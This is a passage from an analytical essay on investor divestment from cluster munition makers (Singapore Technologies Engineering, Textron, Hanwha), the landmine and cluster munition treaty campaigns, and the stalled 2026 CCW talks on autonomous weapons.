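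Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied the boycott of companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, a campaign closer in form to the one against cluster munitions. They examined share prices around the dates when pension funds announced they would sell their shares and when companies announced they would leave the country. Despite the boycott's fame, they found little effect on the companies' value.

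Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain why the effect should be small. Investors who don't mind the excluded shares must end up holding all of them. That leaves their portfolios a little lopsided, and they want a little more return for the extra risk. But most shares rise and fall together, so a few more shares in an arms company and a few less in, say, an aircraft maker change the risk very little. In a simple version of this model, the extra return that an excluded company must offer is

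P × V × w × s/(1 − s) × (1 − r²)

P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares in general rather than safe assets. V is how much more variable the excluded shares are than the market, w is the fraction of the market's value they make up, s is the fraction of all invested wealth that excluders hold, and r is the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 5 percent, V is 2, the excluded companies make up 1 percent of the market, excluders hold a fifth of all wealth, and the correlation is 0.8. The extra return is then about 0.009 percentage points, or about $900,000 a year for a company worth $10 billion. One percent of the market is a high estimate for a list as short as PAX's.

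If the required return of a hypothetical $10 billion company rose by 0.05 of a percentage point, over five times as much, it would cost the company's owners about $5 million a year. The company would do better to drop a weapon that earns $3 million a year, but it would keep one that earns $200 million. Excluders would have to own almost 60 percent of all invested wealth to produce even that increase in the formula above, with the other numbers unchanged.

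Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment is too weak to change what companies invest in, and advise investors with a conscience to keep their shares and use their votes. General Electric's shareholders had little success when they tried that over mines and cluster bombs. Their model also leaves out pressures that do not act through the share price. A lender may refuse to deal with any part of the group, and a chief executive may tire of explaining a minor product at every investor meeting. These pressures are hard to measure, but a company can avoid all of them by dropping the product. As in the invented example, they can outweigh the benefit of keeping a small product line but not a large one.

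### Singapore Technologies Engineering

Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms producers, made artillery shells that each held 64 submunitions. PAX had listed it since 2009. In November 2015 its chief executive, Tan Pheng Hock, told PAX in a letter that the company no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. He explained in the letter that "we often get asked by the investment community" about cluster munitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

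No other maker attributed its exit so plainly to investors. Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions* treated that company's decision as a sign that the norm was spreading beyond the treaties' members, since Singapore had signed neither treaty. The company's public statement does use the language of a norm, saying that "as a responsible military technology manufacturer" it did not make these weapons, and it attached no condition about better fuses.

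But the company had hardly any customers left. Singapore had suspended exports of cluster munitions indefinitely in 2008, and the company told the Monitor in 2010 that it did not produce them for export. The remaining customer was Singapore's own armed forces, and in 2016 a government representative said that they did not intend to replace old stocks as these expired. Investors' questions may have determined when the company stopped and persuaded it to say so publicly, but they probably did not deprive Singapore's army of any shells it wanted.

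Singapore's government did not change its policy after the company refused to make cluster munitions. It kept its stockpile, and in 2021 it still called a blanket ban "counterproductive". It has never promised that Singapore will not make the weapons again.

### Textron

Textron, the American owner of Cessna and Bell helicopters, made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions search for vehicles. Its board decided on August 30, 2016 to end production. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the US securities regulator, attributes this to "reduced orders". It says that sales had depended on foreign customers and that the "current political environment" made it hard to get the approval each sale needed from the administration and Congress. It does not mention investors or the treaty.

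*Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) describes that environment. Saudi Arabia, one of the foreign buyers, had used the bomb in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch found submunitions that had failed to disperse or explode. This cast doubt on the American claim that fewer than 1 percent would fail, the legal basis for exporting the bomb. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House rejected a proposal to block funding for them, 216 to 204.

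Campaigners also saw the influence of investors. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes a financial analyst who wrote just after the announcement that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds. The analyst thought that dropping it might open the shares to "most of Europe". This is good evidence that exclusion lists had shrunk the pool of possible shareholders and that at least one professional thought this mattered. It is weaker evidence about the board's motives, since the analyst was describing a benefit that investors might have overlooked. Textron also had substantial backing, as Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* counted 49 institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in the company.

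The loss of exports can explain the decision without the exclusion lists, but any explanation has to include the stigma against the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) called the existence of the treaty crucial, and the vote would probably not have been so close if few people outside Yemen had heard of the weapon. Disapproval seems to have affected the company mainly through its government, which controlled the sales, and only secondarily through shareholders.

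Textron's decision was hardly a refusal. In a statement to AFP, which Business Standard published, its spokesman presented the exit as a response to demand and called the bomb "a smart, reliable air-to-ground weapon." Nothing the company said ruled out resuming production if orders returned. Beenes and Uiterwaal found that in 2018, after its last delivery, Textron still had contracts to help the Indian air force flight-test the weapon and to provide technical support for American stocks.

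Orbital ATK went further in its public statements, declaring that cluster munitions had no place in a modern army's arsenal. This was a striking change of tone, since its predecessor, Alliant Techsystems, had refused to renounce landmines twenty years earlier. But Orbital ATK had made the rocket motor for Textron's bomb, and had no buyer for the motor once Textron stopped making the bomb.

### Hanwha

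Hanwha's exit fits the theory best, because the company could give up a small business to protect a large one. The group makes chemicals and solar panels as well as weapons. In July 2020 it announced that it would move its cluster munitions business into a separate company. Hwang's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* reports that Hanwha expected this to remove uncertainty about global safety and environmental standards. But PAX's definition covers parent companies, so a subsidiary would not have satisfied PAX or any investor using that definition. That autumn Hanwha decided to sell the business. Park's *What is ESG... Influencing Corporate Value and Investment Evaluation* attributes the change to the group's environmental and social obligations and the expectations of the international community.

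South Korean business reporters also mention commercial motives. Asia Economy's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reports that Hanwha sold its munitions business because it was putting the company at a disadvantage in overseas sales. It adds that another group company, Hanwha Solutions, had sought business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and given up. Dutch law restricts investment in cluster munition makers, and PAX had spent years lobbying Dutch banks. Studies of share prices miss this kind of lost business, where one product gets in the way of a deal elsewhere in the group.

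Hanwha's cluster munitions business was small. Park reports in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)* that Hanwha sold 312,000 of the new company's 400,000 shares for 7.8 billion won, which values the whole company at 10 billion won, or roughly $9 million. Hanwha sold the shares to a vehicle that the munitions employees had set up, and gave the rest to the workers who moved with the business. Closing the plant would have been easier if Hanwha had only wanted to stop making the weapon, but the sale cleared Hanwha's name and kept a supplier for the South Korean army.

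The new company, Korea Defense Industry, still exists. The trade directory Komachine describes it as a specialist in "guided/unguided scatterable munition systems", a phrase broad enough to include cluster munitions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of* reports that, according to South Korea's defense ministry, no company in the country made the weapons in 2020. But the Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports new production there. Investors had persuaded a conglomerate with foreign shareholders to transfer the business to a small firm that has none, and they have no obvious way to influence that firm.

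### Money that the lists don't reach

Of the 88 investors on PAX's 2018 list, 53 were Chinese or South Korean, and only seven were based in countries that had joined the treaty. China Construction Bank had about $950 million in two Chinese producers, and South Korea's National Pension Service had $427 million in South Korean ones. The treaty may partly explain why so few investors came from treaty countries, as PAX argues, but local banks usually finance local companies, and no producer on the list was based in a treaty country. A European bank that excludes Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, may never have financed it in the first place.

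State-owned producers have no private shareholders to persuade. PAX left most of them off its list because it could find no financial links to them. Norinco and another Chinese state company appeared only because they borrowed from banks or sold bonds. Israel's IMI Systems did not appear while the state owned it. When the publicly traded Elbit Systems was about to take over IMI in 2018, PAX asked Elbit to end cluster munition production. Elbit would not comment, but PAX later received information suggesting that production had stopped. PAX added India's Bharat Dynamics to the list in the year the company sold shares to the public. Exclusion lists therefore work better when governments privatize their arms makers, and a government can escape them by ordering from a company it owns. Israel signed a contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap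 International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

Index funds are another gap. They hold every company in a published index, so they drop a weapons maker only if the firm that compiles the index removes it or the fund manager switches to another index. BlackRock and Vanguard, the largest managers of such funds, each had more than $70 million invested in the companies on PAX's 2018 list. Many banks that exclude cluster munition makers from their own investments still sell their customers index funds or funds run by other managers. Beenes and Uiterwaal asked these banks to close the exceptions.

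National laws have similar gaps. Ireland's law covers only public money. The Dutch rule binds private institutions but exempts funds that track an index if the banned companies make up less than 5 percent of it. Belgium's law exempts all index funds. An asset manager with offices in several countries can offer a fund in one country that it could not offer in another.

Even Norway's fund had $4.4 million in a company on PAX's 2018 list. PAX had added three producers that year, so the fund may not have caught up. The sum was trivial for an investor of its size, but the holding shows that investors need to keep checking what companies make, because weapons change and companies merge.

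### Rearmament and Norway's review

Norway has now suspended the process that other investors copied. On November 4, 2025, its parliament asked the government to review the fund's ethical framework, and the government appointed a committee three days later, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Russia's war in Ukraine was only one of the reasons. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* describes a political fight over Norway's policy on Palestine that drew in the fund's investments and the Council's work.

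Rearmament gave critics of the weapons exclusions a strong argument. Norway's own forces were buying arms from companies that the fund could not hold, some of which it had excluded for helping to make nuclear weapons. "Freedom is more important than ESG," Knut Kjaer, the fund's first chief executive, told Reuters in an article that bbc.bm reposted, referring to environmental, social and governance standards. Kjaer asked why Norway should not invest in weapons when Europe had to defend itself against Russia. The argument is much weaker for cluster munitions, which Norway has banned and does not buy. But the fund's rules put nuclear weapons and cluster munitions in the same clause, so a debate about one reopens the rules for both.

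The Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, now in force, still list antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, but only as grounds for identifying companies with which Norges Bank might take action as a shareholder. The Council on Ethics passes its findings to the bank and no longer recommends exclusion. According to *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, the Council will not publish these assessments but will still publish any advice to readmit a company. For now, other investors will therefore see the Council's recommendations only when it advises taking a company off the exclusion list.

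The bank may use its influence well in private. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares so they can ask questions and vote, and Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making cluster munitions after repeated questions from investors. But a small pension fund in another country can't copy what the bank does in private, and a company has less reason to announce that it has given up a weapon if no public list names it.

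The review committee reported on October 15, 2026. *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that the committee wants Norway's Oil Fund to be free to invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that the committee would also give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies. Parliament is due to vote in June 2027.

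Other investors have already gone back to nuclear weapons makers. PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026) found 301 institutions with significant stakes in or loans to such companies, up from 206 a year earlier. Higher arms share prices may account for some of the increase, by raising the value of existing holdings enough to count as significant. Nuclear weapons also differ from cluster munitions because the states that have them reject the treaty banning them and several European governments rely on them for protection. The increase therefore doesn't show that investors have returned to cluster munition makers. PAX stopped counting those investors in 2018, and nobody has published a comparable figure since.

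The Norwegian fund came close to extending exclusion to autonomous weapons. In 2020, an earlier review committee called lethal autonomous weapons "problematic as a matter of principle" and suggested excluding companies that develop them. PAX welcomed this as groundbreaking and predicted from past experience that other investors would follow Norway. The interim guidelines give eight examples of weapons that violate humanitarian principles, including biological weapons and blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons are not among them.

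## How campaigns turned stigma into two treaties, and why talks on autonomous weapons have stalled

Investors who exclude makers of cluster munitions can cite a treaty that defines and bans the weapon, but no such treaty exists for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum that decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions met the same obstacle in the CCW and got their treaties through negotiations outside it.

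### How mines became hard to defend

For most of the twentieth century, soldiers and diplomats thought of antipersonnel mines as ordinary weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes the beliefs that campaigners had to overturn. Mines were legal, hardly anyone doubted that they worked, and they seemed to be defensive weapons that a country laid to protect its border.

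The evidence against landmines came largely from field hospitals. Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published data on mine injuries showing that the problem was larger and more widespread than governments had realized. Photographs of amputees showed individual victims. Campaigners also drew attention to costs that continue after a war, such as clearing the land, losing harvests until it is cleared, and caring for survivors who can no longer earn a living.

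The campaigners sometimes went beyond their evidence. According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's recent counts fit the claim better, though they include casualties from other explosives.

Publicity about the injuries shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had been expected to show that mines did more harm than good, to armies, which now had to show that they needed them. Studies made this difficult by finding that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. Campaigners also likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, which kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control. The comparison implied a ban with no exception for careful users. Alliant's defense in 1996, that American forces used its self-destructing mines with discipline,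 would be irrelevant under such a ban.

Campaigners gave cluster munitions some of the stigma of landmines by calling them "de facto landmines". The 2008 convention also puts the burden of proof on any member that wants to keep a munition with explosive submunitions. The member has to show that the munition has all five exempting features.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

The CCW's original 1980 rules on mines were weak. When its members met to review them in 1995 and 1996, the United States, Russia and China led the talks, and campaigners could speak at the main conference only if a government had put them on its delegation. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that grew to more than a thousand organizations, published lists praising some governments and shaming others. The members still would not agree to a ban, and settled for new restrictions that distinguished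 between "dumb" mines and "smart" ones.

The failure led a group of like-minded governments to seek a ban outside the CCW. Belgium had already banned mines at home, and others had taken steps too. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched the Ottawa process. Unlike in the CCW, a two-thirds majority could decide a disputed point, and only governments that had declared their support for a ban could vote. The participants had therefore agreed on a ban before the talks began and only had to work out its terms. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text but could not block it. Governments signed the treaty 14 months after the process started.

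Supporters of the landmine ban divided the work. Human Rights Watch contributed money and access to decision-makers. The ICRC joined a public campaign for the first time while continuing its private diplomacy. Friendly governments lobbied their allies, and Princess Diana brought the subject to people who did not follow arms control.

Ten years later, Norway did much the same for cluster munitions. At the CCW's review conference in 2006, only 25 states supported a Swedish declaration on the weapon, and campaigners worried that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate a ban in Oslo. But the 25 included several European countries with moderate military power, and others joined as the process gained momentum. Participants could also vote if they failed to reach a consensus, and they adopted the treaty in 2008.

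### Whether companies or governments moved first

The order of events gives little support to the idea that company refusals helped bring about these treaties, so AI companies can take little encouragement from them. Congress suspended American mine exports in 1992, and Belgium passed its ban in 1995. Motorola announced its refusal only in July 1996, and the companies that followed it mostly wrote in the weeks before Canada launched its process or during the talks.

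The refusals came early enough to have influenced the treaty, but it is hard to find a government they influenced. Rosert and Sauer describe in some detail who did what in the mine campaign and credit no manufacturer. The companies were American, so their refusals should have had the most influence in Washington, yet the United States never joined the treaty. In Dyno Nobel's case, the Norwegian state influenced the company instead. The refusals may have helped officials elsewhere argue that a ban would do little harm to industry, but that is a guess.

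The order is clearer for cluster munitions, because every manufacturer that campaigners list as having stopped production did so after states adopted the treaty in 2008. Even the financial pressure before then came partly from governments, through Norway's state-owned fund and Belgium's law against financing producers.

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, so AI companies that refuse to work on them have no agreed definition and must decide for themselves what they are refusing. The campaign against these weapons has sought support from the companies' employees from early on. Tens of thousands of people, many from the technology industry, have signed open letters supporting its goals, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell advised on *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film about small killer drones.

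### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the ones that won bans on antipersonnel mines and blinding lasers. In their framework, campaigners have to describe the weapon in simple, concrete and emotional terms, and connect it to a rule that people already accept. They have to win over influential organizations and sympathetic governments, and put pressure on the rest. They also need a forum that can reach a decision, either by reforming the one they are in or by moving to another.

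| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic injury | Loss of limbs | Blindness | None |
| Legal principle that campaigners invoked | Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants | Weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering | Distinction, and a proposed requirement of human control |
| Leading governments | Canada | Sweden and France | None |
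| Forum | CCW, then the Ottawa process | CCW | CCW |
| Result | Ban in 1997 | Ban in 1995 | Talks without a mandate to negotiate |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most hopeful precedent for the CCW, because its members agreed to it by consensus and before the weapons were in general use. About thirty countries were interested in military lasers, which are silent, need no ammunition and can disable a tank by destroying its sensors, but can also blind its crew. The ICRC mostly avoided publicity and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to build the case against the weapon. Some officials argued that blinding soldiers was better than killing them. The ICRC and its allies replied that the damage was permanent, that no prosthesis could relieve it, and that most people dread blindness more than almost any other wound. Everyone could imagine the injury, even though few soldiers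 had suffered it.

The ban went through because the United States, which had opposed it, renounced the use of such weapons and became one of the ban's main supporters. It also got the wording it preferred. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol prohibits only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. The case shows that the CCW can ban a weapon once the leading military power decides it doesn't need that weapon.

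Rosert and Sauer judge that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, was well organized. By May 2020 it had 160 member organizations in 66 countries and had persuaded many governments to take the subject seriously. Its message suited the weapon less well, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can switch on and off. The same drone might need a person's approval for one attack and choose its own target in the next. Nobody watching from the ground could tell the difference, and the wounds would look like those from any other bomb.

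The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, so opponents of a ban can say that there is nothing yet to regulate. Rosert and Sauer point out in a footnote that at least one fully autonomous weapon was already in service, the Harpy, a munition that circles an area until it finds a target.

They also doubt the claim, adopted from earlier campaigns, that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. Unlike mines, targeting software can get better at this. If it becomes as good as a soldier, a campaign based on its mistakes loses its main argument.

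Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to argue that a machine violates human dignity when it decides who dies, however accurate it is. They also recommend asking states to accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over their weapons, which avoids having to define a forbidden class of machines. They advise campaigners to stay in the CCW and press its members to vote, because the convention does not strictly require consensus. In 2020 they thought it was too early to leave because only 30 members supported a ban and no government had stepped forward to lead, as Canada and Norway had for the earlier treaties.

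### Objections to the advice

The comparison includes only campaigns that won. If losing campaigns also had vivid images, famous supporters and a friendly forum, those advantages would explain less than they seem to. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank these factors or identify a combination that is sure to work. Their advice rests more on their analysis of autonomous weapons than on the two precedents.

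The argument from dignity now has an influential advocate in Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes her on letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions: "That's not something that you can fix with better technology." A skeptic could answer that firing a shell at a map reference shows the victims no more respect than using an algorithm does, and that civilians gain more from an accurate weapon than from having a human decide to kill them. Accuracy tests will not settle this disagreement, because those who make the dignity argument can reply that a gunner can refuse to fire and can be held responsible afterwards.

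The choice of argument also affects what a company would have reason to promise. Objecting to the weapons' mistakes supports refusing only as long as they make those mistakes, whereas an objection such as the one based on dignity supports refusing under any conditions.

A duty to keep human control avoids one problem of definition but creates another. Rosert and Sauer themselves call "meaningful human control" a fuzzy concept and say that most governments pay lip service to it. An army could claim to meet the standard by having an operator approve each target after a glance at a screen. Opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons could both accept such a rule and still disagree about what it requires.

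Their reason for staying in the CCW has also weakened since 2020. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument and 76 that were willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft then under discussion. Of those 76, 70 belonged to the CCW, more than half its membership. Supporters of a treaty are well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states, but some of the states whose participation matters most still oppose one. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

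### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023 the CCW's members instructed a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced successive drafts. The last session ended on September 4, 2026, and the members then had to decide at their November review conference what to do next.

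Supporters of a treaty wanted to begin negotiating at once. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favors binding rules. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 30 days of talks spread over 2027 and 2028. On October 29, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

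Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on November 16. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Most other governments wanted more. In the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the 2023 mandate. Another passage would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". That wording would have left the burden of proof with the weapons' critics.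 Campaigners against mines had shifted that burden to the mines' defenders before they got their treaty.

On Friday the chair's text called for a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. During the night the proposal changed to a protocol, then to an instrument that members would presume to be a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

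ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this work is due to run until 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen less favorably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

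The new mandate is still a small advance on the one from 2023, under which experts were to formulate elements of an instrument. Governments are now to produce the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Governments that want a treaty can use the next two years to write most of one. But Russia and the United States gave nothing up by agreeing to talk, and either can still refuse to make the treaty binding at the end.

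### Why some governments object

Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article on the main governments' positions. The United States would largely leave each country to control its own weapons in line with the laws of war, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on the subject. Britain did not back an Irish-led call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, and has previously argued that existing international law is sufficient.

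That position has some merit. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. These rules apply to autonomous drones as they do to rifles. Hinds agrees that commanders remain responsible for using force lawfully, whatever weapon they choose. A government that takes these duties seriously may think a treaty would add little, and may worry that a badly drafted one would forbid useful systems.

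But the same rules covered mines before 1997. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal, but mines themselves were lawful, and each army could judge whether it was using them properly. The Mine Ban Treaty took that judgment away from its members. The existing rules also don't specify how much a person must know about a target, or how long a machine may search unsupervised, for the decision to be more than nominally human. Supporters of a treaty want answers that apply to everyone, whereas national policies can differ between countries and change with the government.

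Opponents of a ban also argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Rosert and Sauer list the claimed advantages: the weapons might aim more precisely and need fewer people, and they can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link and react faster than a human operator. Rosert and Sauer accept that improved machines might come to comply with the laws of war at least as well as remotely operated weapons.

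Human control has not been enough to protect civilians. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and adds that humans still controlled them, though very remotely. Campaigners mention such deaths as a reason to act quickly, but deaths caused by human-controlled drones are not evidence that autonomy makes drones more dangerous. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer bystanders than the weapons used in its place, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

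That autonomous weapons might be more precise is a better argument for permitting accurate ones than for having no rules. A treaty could in principle allow a system that had proved accurate in tests open to outside inspection. Armies also have reasons to let a weapon choose its targets even when it is less accurate than a person, because it can be faster and harder to jam. Without a common standard, each government would decide for itself, usually in secret, whether its weapons were accurate enough.

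Some governments question whether anyone could verify a treaty. This objection is hard to answer, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's exterior how its software picks targets. Other governments say the subject is still too vague to regulate. That objection has become weaker because the ICRC and the campaign both adopted a working definition that came from Pentagon policy, though governments can still disagree about borderline cases, as they did over cluster munitions.

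National interests also play a part. AFP describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to be constrained. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation in Geneva reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions permitting negotiations of any kind. That explains Russia's behavior there, but it gives other governments no reason they could weigh.

### Ways around the veto

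Supporters of a treaty could demand a vote in the CCW, as Rosert and Sauer suggest. If all 98 states in the campaign's count were CCW members, they would make up more than three-quarters of its 128 members. Some may not be, but Løvold also reports that earlier in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol. The supporters chose to keep making concessions. Many probably value the forum because the major military powers take part, and Russia could walk out if they called a vote. A vote would not bind Russia in any case, since a CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it.

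The General Assembly decides by vote and includes dozens of countries that have never joined the CCW. It convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The 163 votes in October suggest that it could also convene one on autonomous weapons, though voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than voting to open treaty negotiations. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness as the nuclear treaty, which has not required any member to give up a warhead because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

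A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as in Ottawa and Oslo. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW. One government would have to issue the invitation, pay for much of the process and accept complaints from its allies. The seven countries that proposed negotiations in October are the obvious candidates, and they have far more declared support than Norway had when it started talks on cluster munitions.

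That support is largely untested. A government that backs a treaty in the CCW knows that Russia will probably block it, so it gives up nothing by doing so. Rosert and Sauer give two earlier examples of such statements. President Macron of France had said he was "dead against" autonomous weapons, and German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013, yet in 2020 Austria was the only EU member among the 30 states that supported one. France and Germany did join the Irish-led call in October 2026, but it is unclear whether they would negotiate without the United States. In the Ottawa process, Canada let only declared supporters of a ban vote. Using the same rule here would soon show how many of the 98 were serious.

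### What a treaty without the major powers could do

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer credited the Mine Ban Treaty with almost ending the use, production and trade of antipersonnel mines, even among countries that had not joined. The five withdrawals along Russia's border in 2025 make that look too optimistic, and the American record on cluster munitions shows that a treaty can easily get credit for a change that began before it. Still, both treaties bound many countries that had made or used the weapons, and gave investors and campaigners a standard to apply to companies in other countries.

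A treaty on autonomous weapons could do some of this. It would matter most if countries with large arms industries joined. France, Germany and Italy would give up more by joining than Britain and France did by backing the mine ban, because they expect to need autonomous weapons. A clause against assisting others, like the one in the earlier treaties, could require members to stop their companies from supplying targeting software to armies outside the treaty. It could also give banks in member states a reason to avoid companies that make such weapons anywhere.

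Other parts of the mine ban would be hard to copy. A government that regrets joining it has no mines left, but one that gave up autonomous targeting could keep the same drones with a person approving each strike, then restore the function with a software update. That would make it easy to leave or cheat on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Outsiders would also struggle to catch a violation, because the wreck of a drone may not reveal whether an operator approved the attack, whereas a mine in the ground is evidence that someone laid it.

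Military cooperation would also complicate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions convention lets its members fight alongside the United States but not use the weapon themselves. That distinction is fairly easy to follow when the weapon is a bomb on an American aircraft. It would be much less clear if allied forces shared sensors and software, and one army's data helped another army's drone choose a target.

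Armies also have more to lose than they did in 1997, when studies were finding that mines achieved little. Nobody has shown that autonomy is useless in war, and a country that expects its enemy to jam its drones has a strong reason to want it. A treaty might therefore attract more members if it covered less. The Mine Ban Treaty did not ban antitank mines, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could leave out those that attack missiles, ships or vehicles. Governments would keep many of the uses they value most, and the treaty would still cover the use that troubles the public most. But it would offer little protection to people inside a vehicle that a machine mistook for a military one.

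## How holdout states and their suppliers kept banned weapons in production

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without Russia and the United States, as the treaties on mines and cluster munitions did. Most governments that joined those treaties have complied, and many destroyed large arsenals to comply. Governments outside the treaties have kept making the weapons, and when a manufacturer quit, a determined buyer could find another. Five countries left the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026, and one of them, Lithuania, also left the cluster munitions treaty.

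### What the members gave up

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty had finished destroying their stocks by late 2025. Greece and Ukraine still had mines, despite deadlines of 2008 and 2010. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the membership at 162 after five states left and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined.

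Members of the cluster munitions convention have a better record. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring the weapons since joining. Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026, and Mali is a member, but the Monitor could not establish who used them.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
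| Departures | Five, December 2025 to early 2026 | One, March 2025 |
| Stocks that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Countries on the Monitor's list of producers | 12 (2025) | 18 (2026) |
| Those with signs of recent production | 4 | 9 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other mines and unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |
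| Sources | Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor; MAG | Mines Action Canada |

Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all of them except Argentina have joined the treaty, according to UN News (2025). This count overstates how closely ending production is tied to joining, because a country outside the treaty stays on the list of producers until it promises never to make the weapon. Singapore is still listed, although Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making cluster munitions in 2015.

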